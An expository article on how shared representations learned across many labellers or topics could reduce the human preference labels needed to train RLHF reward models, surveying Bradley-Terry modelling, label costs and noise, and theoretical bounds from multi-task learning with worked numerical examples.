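# Multi-task representation learning as a way to need fewer human preference labels in language model training

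## Preference labels, reward models and shared representations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. Developers of language models use it to make answers more helpful, clearer or safer. The judgements are usually preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt one person thinks is better. Collecting labels takes time and money, and people often disagree about which answer is better.

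Multi-task representation learning is a proposed way to train language models with fewer human preference labels. People with different tastes may still respond to the same few properties of an answer. If so, a developer could learn those properties once, from labels that many people have already given. For a new person or group, the developer would then need only enough labels to estimate how much each property matters to them.

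### From human choices to a trained model

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. That reward needs a formula, and nobody knows how to write one for "a good answer". An alternative is to infer the goal from comparisons, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

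*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for training language models after pre-training, which dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and has three stages. A pre-trained model only continues text, so the developer first trains it on example answers until it responds to questions. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, people choose between them, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect and optimising hard for its score tends to exploit its errors.

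A separate reward model lets developers get more use from a limited number of labels because, once trained, it can score any number of answers that no person has looked at. Developers can also test it in isolation before relying on it. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, so they still need labels. RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pre-training. Lambert describes a growing share of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, while preference methods remain the main tool for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

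*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical pair of answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't show which of these differences led to the preference. Only labels on many pairs can separate their effects.

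### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all work on reward models uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, r1 for the first and r2 for the second, and the chance that a person prefers the first depends only on the gap between them:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

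If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so labels can determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

During training, the reward model scores both answers in a labelled pair, this formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the answer the person chose, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability. With the scores above, it is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second, so choices to which the model gave a lower probability change it more.

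Under the formula, a choice is partly random even when the scores are exactly right. When two answers' scores differ by 1, the worse answer is still chosen 27% of the time, so a handful of labels can easily favor it.

### A score from a linear layer

A language model represents a prompt and answer together as a list of numbers called an embedding. This is often the model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The usual reward model adds one linear layer, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this layer as a matrix with d rows and one column, where d is the length of the embedding, so the layer has d weights to learn.

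Language model embeddings can contain thousands of numbers. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. They also show that with a linear score, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings, because the gap in scores equals the weights applied to that difference. With a 4,096-number embedding, each label supplies one noisy yes-or-no observation about a weighted sum with 4,096 unknown weights.

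The count of d unknowns is exact only when the underlying language model stays fixed. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a reward model close to that case. Its designers freeze the language model, read states from six of its layers, and train only five linear scores, which they add together. More often, developers train the language model too. In *CRISP* (2026), which concerns judgements of cultural propriety, the researchers add a linear layer to models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and train both together. Such a reward model has far more than d adjustable numbers, though most of them start from useful values found in pre-training. Arguments that count unknowns in the linear layer therefore apply directly only to reward models built on frozen language models, and by analogy to the rest.

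### What a label costs and how much it tells

Estimates of the price of a human preference label differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because the work differs. Lambert puts one label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for labour alone, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for a team of fewer than twenty trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

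Differences in labeling time explain much of the spread. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took annotators 419 seconds, or eight to nine labels an hour. Buying labels in bulk adds other overheads. Lambert puts a smaller data vendor contract at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries, and says the buyer often has to throw out much of the early batches.

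The labels are also noisy. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs for helpfulness and agreed on 80% of them. On 50 pairs of summaries they agreed on 60%, where chance would give about 50%. An often-cited agreement rate from Anthropic's early RLHF work is 63%. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts each rated on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. When the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

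Some of this disagreement reflects different tastes and some is chance. The proportions matter because a method that tries to learn what each person likes can learn nothing from chance disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A person who picks their favoured answer with probability 0.8 each time would repeat a choice at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Four people with identical tastes and the same 0.8 probability, split into two groups of two, would also produce a result much like Jha's. Among pairs where both groups agree internally, the groups would name opposite winners about 11% of the time. This calculation is rough, because it ignores ties and treats every pair as equally hard, but it shows that establishing that people want different things takes many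 labels from the same person, not just a disagreement rate.

If an AI judge costs only a cent per label, there may be little reason to economise on human labels. Results from Banerjee and colleagues support this objection. They trained three open models on either human or AI-generated preference data, and on helpfulness the human data never did better at a matched budget. It pulled ahead for two of the three models only when they spent $13,000 on it, more than ten times the largest budget for AI data. On summaries, it never pulled ahead. A language model evaluated the results, though it agreed with each of the two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

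The case for human labels is stronger when the preferences belong to a particular person or group. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A cheap AI judge is a good substitute for a group whose preferences it already matches, but a new group with different preferences still has to be asked for its own labels.

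### Learning many tasks together

Multi-task learning is older than language models. Caruana (1993) named it in *Multitask Learning*, and later work cites the version in Caruana (1997), a longer study also titled *Multitask Learning*. A neural network normally learns one task, but Caruana trained a single network on several related tasks at once, with one shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task. Features that the hidden layer learned for one task were then available to the others.

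In one experiment, Caruana trained a network to predict the steering direction from a 32-pixel strip of a simulated road. Caruana added eight more outputs, such as the number of lanes and the positions of the road's edges. The steering error fell by 15.9% compared with the best network trained on steering alone with the same images. Two of the nine tasks showed no gain. Caruana also points out that better features can instead be used to reach the same accuracy with fewer training examples, which is the use that matters for preference labels.

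In that experiment, steering improved without any extra steering examples, but the network received nine training signals per image instead of one. The simulator supplied the other eight with no labeling work. In a study of pneumonia patients, the extra signals were 35 laboratory results already in a hospital database, but for pictures of doors, someone had to mark the features with a mouse. Sharing a representation across tasks can therefore reduce the labels needed for the task of interest while increasing the total, and whether that increase matters depends on whether someone has to produce the other labels.

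Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply multi-task representation learning to human preferences. They treat users who label by different criteria as separate tasks, and their motivation is that a developer typically has many such tasks but little data on each.

Suppose, for example, that labellers react only to an answer's length, accuracy and warmth of tone. Three weights then fully describe each labeller's preferences, even if two labellers often choose differently. Answer 1 is one unit longer, one unit more accurate and one unit colder than answer 2. Anna mildly dislikes length (−0.5 per unit), cares a lot about accuracy (+2) and likes some warmth (+0.5). For her, the gap in scores is −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 1, so she prefers answer 1 with a probability of 73%. Ben likes warmth as much as Anna does, but he dislikes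 length more (−1) and cares less about accuracy (+0.5). His gap is −1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so he prefers answer 1 with a probability of only 27%.

The three properties are called a shared representation, meaning a set of k features that are computed from the embedding and used by all tasks, with k much smaller than d. Anna's three numbers are her task weights. The people whose labels the developer uses to learn the features are the source tasks, and the new person from whom the developer hopes to collect fewer labels is the target task. Once the features are known, the developer has to estimate only three numbers for a new person, instead of the 4,096 in a new linear layer.

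Real features need not have names or be listed in advance, because training searches for whatever directions in the embedding the source tasks share. Evidence that labellers share a short list of reasons is easy to overrate. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators explained their choices by selecting from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" or "other". The researchers wrote these options, so the study shows that annotators can use the categories, but not how much of people's preferences the categories capture.

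### Three things called a task

The literature uses "task" for at least three things: a person, a topic and a dataset. Each is a source of preferences with its own reward function. How tasks differ from one another depends on which meaning is used, and a shared representation has to work despite those differences.

If each person is treated as a separate task, the prompts and answers can stay the same across tasks while the preferences vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the standard resource for this setting. Its participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the replies. The dataset focuses on value-laden and culturally controversial subjects, where people differ most. Each person contributes few labels, a shortage that sharing a representation across people should relieve.

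When tasks are defined by topic or skill, they differ in subject matter. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as containing 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each label records which of two comments a forum's readers favoured as a group. The dataset can therefore show whether a method transfers well to new content, such as from the cooking forum to the legal one, but not whether it can distinguish one reader's preferences from another's, because individual preferences aren't recorded.

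Preference datasets differ in nearly everything at once, including who labelled them, which prompts the labellers saw, which models wrote the answers and what the instructions said. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three datasets on a list of personality traits and measures how relevant each trait is to a dataset's comparisons. Bold and italic text scores 0.60 for relevance in data from a public chatbot arena, 0.31 in MultiPref and 0.02 in PRISM. People favour most traits to a fairly similar degree in all three datasets, which is encouraging for sharing features across them. One exception is politeness, which labellers in MultiPref and PRISM prefer but those in the arena data do not appear to.

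A result about one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, features learned from eighteen forums may work well on a nineteenth but still miss how Anna's preferences differ from Ben's, if the forum votes averaged out that difference.

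## Why sharing a representation should save labels, and when it cannot

The argument for sharing starts by counting the weights that training has to determine. Suppose a developer wants reward models for M people, each treated as a separate task. With an embedding of d numbers, separate linear layers have Md weights in all. A shared representation of k features has kd weights, because each feature is a weighted sum of the d numbers. Each person then adds only k task weights, so the total is kd + kM, or k(d + M).

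With d = 4,096, k = 8 and M = 1,000, separate models have 4,096,000 unknowns and the shared version has 40,768, about a hundredth as many. One more person adds only 8 unknowns if the developer already has the features, and 4,096 otherwise. This comparison is based on the assumption that eight features can capture real preferences, which has to be tested empirically.

The exact number of free parameters in a set of features is slightly lower than 32,768, because different sets of features can produce identical scores. For example, swapping two features along with their weights leaves the scores unchanged. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, give the number as k(d − k), which is 32,704 here.

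### Who pays for the source labels

For a new person, the count falls by a factor of 512. The total can still rise, as it did with Caruana's extra training signals, and we can calculate the increase from the count.

If the developer has to buy the source labels for the sake of one target task, sharing is not worthwhile. It adds 40,768 unknowns on the source side to save 4,088 on the target side, about ten times as many as it saves. Using fewer source tasks hardly helps, because most of the added unknowns are the kd weights in the features. Finding eight feature directions in the embedding takes at least eight source tasks, which brings the count to 32,832. That is about as many unknowns as eight separate reward models would have at 4,096 each, and the developer needs only one model.

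The comparison changes when the developer wants a model for every source task as well:

| Number of tasks (M) | Unknowns, separate models | Unknowns, shared features | Shared, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 32,832 | 4,104 |
| 9 | 36,864 | 32,840 | 3,649 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 33,568 | 336 |
| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 40,768 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 40,960,000 | 112,768 | 11 |

Sharing needs fewer labels once M exceeds kd/(d − k), which is barely more than k when d is large. Here that means nine tasks. A developer who has no use for the source models can still save labels overall if enough new people arrive. With 1,000 source tasks, sharing needs fewer labels in total from the tenth new person onward. If the source labels already exist, perhaps from an earlier project, sharing saves labels from the first new person onward.

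### From unknowns to labels

The number of labels needed depends on the number of unknowns, the noise in the labels and the accuracy the developer wants. In ordinary regression, the simplest case, each label is the true score plus random noise. With p unknowns, n labels and noise of variance σ², the average squared error due to limited data is roughly σ²p/n. To reduce this to a tenth of the noise variance, a developer needs about ten labels per unknown. That is 80 labels for a new person if the features are already available and 40,960 if not. At a dollar a label, those would cost $80 and about $41,000, and the labels for 1,000 source people would cost about $408,000. Noisier labels or a stricter target would raise all these figures by the same factor.

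Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022), in *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, show the count at work inside a formal bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels that suffice are:

source labels, in total: k(d + M) × (σ² / allowed error) × coverage factor

target labels: k × (σ² / allowed error)

The coverage factor depends on how well the source tasks represent the target task. It is at most about k if the source tasks use all the features evenly, but can be as large as M otherwise.

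Most of the theory below concerns ordinary regression. Preference labels are choices and not noisy numbers, so they need a separate theorem.

### What the theorems guarantee

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gave the first general analysis. Baxter assumes that tasks come from a common pool, such as the problems of telling each handwritten character from all the others. With M tasks, the number of examples that suffices for each task has the form a + b/M, where a is the number needed when the right features are already available and b measures how many possible sets of features training has to choose among. The last column of the table follows the same pattern, with a = 8 and b = 32,768. For feature learning, Baxter finds that the saving can range from nothing to a reduction in examples per task by a factor of M.

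Baxter also shows that features that work well on enough source tasks will probably work well on new tasks from the same pool. He describes an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was then used to learn 2,600 others. However, the guarantee is only for the average over the pool. If the average loss on new tasks is 0.05, as many as a quarter of them could still have a loss of 0.2 or more. A representation used to learn people's preferences could therefore be good on average and still serve a sizeable minority of them badly.

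Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, tightened this kind of analysis. Their bound on the extra error for a new task shrinks roughly as 1/√M + 1/√n, where M is the number of source tasks and n is the number of labels per task. The first term, which is the error from learning the features, does not shrink with more labels per task. They explain this with an extreme case in which each task has only one possible example. Collecting that example repeatedly adds no information, so only the number of tasks matters. By the same logic, we learn nothing about other kinds of people by asking the same twenty people more questions.

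This guarantee needs very many tasks. For one kind of binary classification, Maurer and colleagues say sharing is safe to rely on when the number of tasks, M, is much larger than k²d, which is 262,144 when k = 8 and d = 4,096.

They also identify a case in which sharing isn't worth the effort. The relevant d is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary substantially, not the embedding's length. If it is already close to k, a separate model has little to learn, so sharing a representation saves few labels. For example, if 4,096-number embeddings vary mostly in a few dozen directions, the saving would be much smaller than 512-fold.

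Two groups independently found in early 2020 that, under stronger assumptions, every source label helps. Both analysed a two-stage procedure. The first stage uses the labels from all source tasks to search for the features and task weights that together give the smallest squared error. The second stage freezes the features, computes the k feature values for each answer in the target task, and fits k weights to the target labels by ordinary regression.

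Let N be the total number of source labels and n the number of target labels. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the extra error on the target task, up to constants and logarithms, by

σ² × (kd/N + k/n)

compared with σ²d/n for a model trained on the target labels alone. The first term is the price of not knowing the features, and the second is the price of fitting k weights. With σ² = 1, 80 target labels bring the second term down to 0.1, and it takes 327,680 source labels to do the same for the first. A separate model would need 40,960 labels for an error of 0.1. The theorem therefore agrees with the simple count that buying source labels for one target costs about k times as much as training a separate model.

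The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each task's true score is an exact weighted sum of the same k features, and the noise is Gaussian.
- The embeddings have no heavy tails, and the source answers vary in every direction in which the target answers vary.
- The source tasks' weights cover all k features about evenly.
- The target's weights don't lean on any one direction much more than average. Du and colleagues can drop this assumption, but the bound may then be up to k times larger.
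- There are at least 2k source tasks, each with many more than d labels, while the target task has many more than k.

The requirement of more than d labels per source task is hard to meet when each source task is one person's preferences. With a 4,096-number embedding, each person would have to supply well over 4,096 labels, which is enough to start training a separate model for that person. Participants in PRISM supplied far fewer. The requirement is easier to meet when the tasks are topics. The 18 Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset average about 21,000 preferences each, and 18 tasks are just enough for k = 8.

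Tripuraneni and colleagues cover the opposite case, with many source tasks and very few labels from each. Their bound is k²d/N + k/n, which is k times worse in the first term. But it can hold even if each source task has only a handful of labels, too few to learn that task on its own, as long as there are on the order of kd tasks or more (32,768 in the running example). The bound needs N to exceed about k²d, or 262,144 labels, the same number that counted tasks in Maurer and colleagues' result.

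To find the features, the method multiplies each embedding by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, weights that matrix by the square of the label, averages over all the source data, and keeps the k strongest directions. Labels tend to be larger in magnitude when the embedding points along a feature that somebody cares about, so those directions stand out in the average.

This method requires Gaussian embeddings, and it fails for preference labels. If the label is +1 when a person prefers the first answer and −1 otherwise, its square is always 1, so the average contains no information about anyone's preferences. Multiplying two labels from the same person would preserve that information, but the theorem does not cover that estimator.

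Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover an arbitrary set of k features from fewer than about kd source labels. The only way to need fewer is to know something about the features in advance, for instance from pre-training.

Their simulations, which all use 100-number inputs and five true features, show that sharing can help or hurt. With 25 labels from each source task and 25 on the new task, the shared features clearly improved predictions. With five labels per source task and 2,500 on the new task, sharing did significantly worse than training on the new task alone, because the shared features were inaccurate and the new task had plenty of labels of its own. In a third simulation, predictions on the new task improved as the labels per source task increased, with the number of source tasks fixed at 20. Extra labels from the same source tasks can therefore help,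 provided those tasks already cover the features.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, a follow-up by Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), gives the result closest to preference labels because it covers logistic regression, where labels are yes or no. Once the features are known, the extra loss on a new task shrinks as √(k/n), compared with √(d/n) for a separate model. Reaching an extra loss of 0.1 would take about 800 labels instead of 409,600, again ignoring constants. The ratio is still 512, but both numbers are ten times as high as in the regression example because this bound improves more slowly as labels are added. The theorem also requires each source task to have at least on the order of d labels.

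### Source tasks have to use every feature

All the guarantees from 2020 depend on task diversity. The model learns the features only through the source tasks' labels, so if no source task gives any weight to a feature, the labels contain no information about it. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the missing feature could then be any direction outside those the source tasks use, and that no method can recover it.

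The table shows four possible sets of weights that two source people could give to two features, accuracy and warmth. The last column gives the usual measure of diversity, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ, where w is a person's list of weights. It measures how strongly the source people use the direction they use least.

| Weights on (accuracy, warmth) | What the source labels can reveal | Diversity |
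|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | Accuracy only | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) | One fixed blend of the two | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | Both, but weakly | 0.07 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Both | 2 |

In the first row, the source people vary in how much they care about accuracy, and none of them cares about warmth. Suppose a new person, Cara, has weights of 1 on accuracy and 2 on warmth. Answer 1 is one unit more accurate than answer 2 and one unit colder. Cara's score for answer 1 minus her score for answer 2 is 1 − 2 = −1, so she has a 27% chance of preferring answer 1. A reward model that has learned only the accuracy feature will predict that she probably prefers answer 1. If accuracy and warmth are independent and normally distributed with similar spreads, this model will pick the answer that Cara scores higher in only about 65% of pairs. More labels from her won't fix this, because few-shot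 adaptation adjusts the weights on existing features and cannot add a new one.

The source people in the second row use both features, but their labels reveal only one blend of them because both people value accuracy exactly twice as much as warmth. In the third row, they place the same weight on warmth but differ on accuracy, so their labels can separate the two features. Training can therefore find a feature even when people agree on its weight, though the low score of 0.07 means that this takes many more labels than in the fourth row.

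Tripuraneni and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, generalise this to features and tasks that need not be linear. They call a set of source tasks diverse if any representation that does well on them on average also does reasonably well on the worst new task under consideration. In their definition, ν measures how much errors can grow between the source tasks and the new one, and ε is the error that remains even when the representation is perfect for the source tasks.

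A set of source tasks can count as diverse even if few of them use a feature that the target needs. Chen and colleagues give an example in which only one of M source tasks uses the feature that the target needs, and the others use only other features. If a developer collects equal numbers of labels from every source task, the bound on source labels is M times larger than if the developer concentrates on the one relevant task. With 1,000 source tasks, equal collection would take nearly all the labels from people whose preferences are irrelevant to the target. Chen and colleagues propose estimating each source task's relevance, meaning its coefficient when the target's weights are expressed as a mixture of the source tasks' weights, and collecting more labels from tasks where it is high.

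The answers in the source data must also differ in the qualities that labellers care about. If every answer is equally warm, the model can't learn from the labels that warmth matters, however much the labellers care about it. This is a greater risk when each task is a topic or dataset than when each task is a different person judging the same answers.

### A diversity condition for a fixed set of users

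Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, applies the idea of diversity directly to preference labels and studies when learning can reach the fastest possible rates. The paper uses the model described above, in which users share features but have separate weights, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two answers.

Kang measures success by regret, the gap in a user's reward between the best available answer and the one the learned scores rank highest. In the online setting, the system repeatedly generates answers for a user, observes a choice and refits the model. The fastest rate there means total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. In the offline setting, where the labels already exist, the fastest rate means the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so cutting the allowed regret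 to a tenth takes a fixed number of extra labels instead of ten times as many.

The diversity condition concerns alternative sets of features that leave every user's weights almost unchanged but would lead the system to recommend a worse answer. It holds if every such alternative also changes users' scores by a noticeable amount on average, so that their choices would eventually reveal the error. Their choices need not reveal a feature that never affects which answer is best. Kang shows that the condition holds whenever the users' weights span all the features, which is the same requirement as a diversity score above zero in the table.

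Kang proves that, under this condition, a greedy learner, which fits the existing data as well as possible and makes no special effort to explore, has bounded regret. Without the condition, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang therefore describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

These results rest on two further assumptions. One is a regularity condition, which requires the possible features and weights to lie in a closed, bounded set and the scores to vary continuously. The other is that, for practically every user and prompt, one answer beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. This margin makes such fast rates possible, because once the scores are accurate enough to identify the best answer, the remaining errors don't change which answer is chosen. The margin assumption is demanding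 for language models, which can nearly always produce a paraphrase that is just as good. Kang defends it on the grounds that people can't reliably judge tiny differences in quality anyway, so it is reasonable to treat such answers as one.

The claim that the diversity condition is necessary looks weaker than it sounds. Kang's offline rate follows from the two further assumptions without that condition, and those assumptions appear to guarantee that it holds. The theorem covers a fixed, finite set of users. If none of them uses a feature, missing it doesn't change the best answer for any of them. The condition could then fail only through a sequence of alternatives whose scores get ever closer to the true ones but still lead to worse answers, and the fixed margin seems to rule that out. If so, the logarithmic lower bound applies to a case that cannot arise under the paper's assumptions. Diversity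 matters much more for somebody like Cara, who arrives after training and cares about something earlier users ignored, but Kang's theorems don't cover new users.

The simulations fit the positive half of the theory. The online one has ten users and ten features, and for each user 100 prompts with 100 candidate answers. Over 400,000 rounds, total regret rose mostly early on and then levelled off, at all three settings of how strongly the system favoured high-scoring answers. Kang ran each setting once, on the same simulated population. That population was diverse by design, so the runs did not test what happens without diversity. In offline simulations with 10, 50 and 100 users, regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of labels grew.

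These simulations also don't measure how many labels sharing saves. Each simulated reward is a weighted sum of the 25 products formed by multiplying each of five numbers for the prompt by each of five for the answer. Separate models for ten users would have 250 unknown weights. A model with ten shared features would have 350, because it needs 250 to define the features and ten more for each user. By this count, sharing is a disadvantage with ten users but halves the number of unknowns with 100.

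### When tasks share features only roughly

Real tasks are unlikely to share exactly k features. Part of what a new person cares about may lie outside the shared representation, or the learned features may point in slightly wrong directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that if the learned features are off by an angle whose sine is δ, the error bound on a new task with n labels becomes δ² + k/n. More labels on the new task shrink k/n but not δ². Preferences that lie outside the shared representation have a similar effect.

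Suppose the shared features miss 10% of the variation in a new person's scores, and set both that variation and the noise to 1. With 80 labels, the error is about 0.2, of which 0.1 comes from the missed variation and 0.1 from having few labels. Exact features would give half that error. With thousands of labels, the error levels off near 0.1. A separate model trained on n labels has an error of about 4,096/n, so it needs roughly 41,000 labels to get below 0.1. If the shared features miss half of the variation, the separate model needs only about 8,200 labels to do better. A rough representation can therefore be much better than none for someone who gives a few dozen labels, but it can increase the error for a large customer or a popular topic with tens of thousands.

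A developer can also avoid a sharp cut-off at k features. Du and colleagues analyse a version that places no limit on the number of features and instead penalises large weights. A new task can then use features that the source tasks use heavily with little penalty, and features that they use lightly with a larger one. The relevant measure of dimension is the "intrinsic rank" of the source tasks' weights, which counts strong directions almost fully and weak ones only slightly. It is the square of the sum of the directions' strengths (their singular values), divided by the sum of the squared strengths. With eight directions of strength 1 and a hundred of strength 0.05, an ordinary count gives 108 dimensions, but the intrinsic rank is 13²/8.25, or about 20.

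Sharing helps in this setting if the intrinsic rank is well below the effective dimension of the embeddings. The guarantee is weaker than in the exact case because the error falls with the square root of the number of labels. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. The target task must also resemble the source tasks, meaning that its weights follow the same pattern of strong and weak directions. If a person's main concern is one that the source tasks barely covered, the penalty pushes the reward model away from the feature that captures that concern.

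Another option is to start from the shared features and adjust them slightly as a new person's labels accumulate. This fine-tuning could in principle remove the error floor, but it would bring back some of the unknowns that sharing had eliminated. The 2020 theorems do not cover it because they assume the features are frozen before the first target label arrives.

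## A theorem for pairwise human preferences

Chen and Wang prove a theorem about sharing features when the labels are people's choices between pairs of answers. The theorem also allows for collecting more labels from some source tasks than from others. In the main result, the number of target labels grows with k, the number of shared features, instead of d, the length of the embedding. With k = 8 and d = 4,096, this gives the same 512-fold reduction as before. However, the result applies as the allowed error becomes very small. At moderate accuracy, the method's first stage can require more target labels than sharing features saves.

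### Prompts, answers and comparisons

Chen and Wang treat preference learning as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner picks an action and gets feedback only on what it tried. Here the actions are answers to a prompt. The problem is "contextual" because the best answer depends on the prompt, and "dueling" because the feedback is a comparison between two answers. Each task supplies random pairs of answers from a fixed distribution, so the learner doesn't choose which answers to compare, as it would in an ordinary dueling bandit problem. The developer decides only how many pairs to label from each task.

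There are M source tasks and one target task. The reward in task m is a weighted sum of the embedding's d numbers, with a list of weights θₘ. If x is the embedding of the first answer minus that of the second, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·θₘ))

The embedding is fixed and known, as in a reward model built on a frozen language model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes the same assumption for a single task.

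Chen and Wang also make the restrictive assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards of two answers then differ by at most 1, so people would choose the best possible answer over the worst at most 73% of the time. For people to choose one answer over another 99% of the time, the rewards must differ by 4.6. The theory can allow larger differences, but the number of labels needed may rise steeply.

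### Task relevance

Two assumptions connect the tasks. The first is the shared representation: θₘ = Bwₘ, where B is a matrix with d rows and k columns that defines the features, and wₘ holds the k task weights. The second is that the target's weights are a mixture of the source tasks' weights:

θ* = ν₁θ₁ + ν₂θ₂ + … + ν_Mθ_M

The coefficient νₘ is the relevance of source task m. The theorem doesn't cover somebody like Cara, who values warmth when none of the source people do, because her preferences can't be written as a mixture of theirs.

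Anna's weights on length, accuracy and warmth were (−0.5, 2, 0.5), and Ben's were (−1, 0.5, 0.5). If Dan's preferences are halfway between theirs, his coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. Eve doesn't care about length but cares a great deal about accuracy, with weights (0, 3.5, 0.5). These are twice Anna's weights minus Ben's, so her coefficients are 2 and −1.

Both mixtures are exact, but Eve's is more sensitive to mistakes because it doubles any error in the estimate of Anna's weights. In the theorem, this sensitivity is measured by ‖ν‖₁, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 1 for Dan and 3 for Eve. The bound on the number of source labels grows with the square of ‖ν‖₁, so it is nine times as high for Eve. When there are more source tasks than features, many mixtures can produce the same target. If the relevance is unknown, Chen and Wang aim for the mixture with the smallest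 ‖ν‖₁.

### Labels that are about equally informative

A further assumption concerns Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about the unknown weights. For task m, it is a d × d matrix, the average of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where p is the probability that the person prefers the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time, so a label in the second case is about 25 times less informative. Because of the factor xxᵀ, labels reveal more about directions in which the two answers differ.

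Chen and Wang assume that these matrices are similar across all source and target tasks. Each one must lie between C₁E and C₂E in every direction, with the same matrix E and constants C₁ and C₂ for every task. This is reasonable if each task is a person and everybody judges answers from the same pool. The distribution of x is then the same for every person, and with gaps of at most 1, p(1 − p) always lies between 0.197 and 0.25. The assumption is less reasonable if each task is a topic, because two recipes may differ in other directions of the embedding than two pieces of legal advice do.

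### How many labels to take from each source

The idea of sampling source tasks unequally comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied regression. Their bound on the target's error includes the sum of νₘ²/nₘ over the source tasks, where nₘ is the number of labels from task m. A highly relevant task with few labels makes this sum large. They therefore took labels in proportion to νₘ², using the mixture whose weights νₘ have the smallest sum of squares.

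Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a better rule in *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso*. For a fixed total of N labels, the sum reaches its minimum of ‖ν‖₁²/N when nₘ is proportional to |νₘ|. Equal sampling gives M‖ν‖₂²/N, where ‖ν‖₂² is the sum of the squared coefficients. For two source tasks with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, the proportional rule gives 1/N and equal sampling gives 1.36/N. Sampling in proportion to the squared coefficients also gives 1.36/N, because it takes too few labels from the less relevant task.

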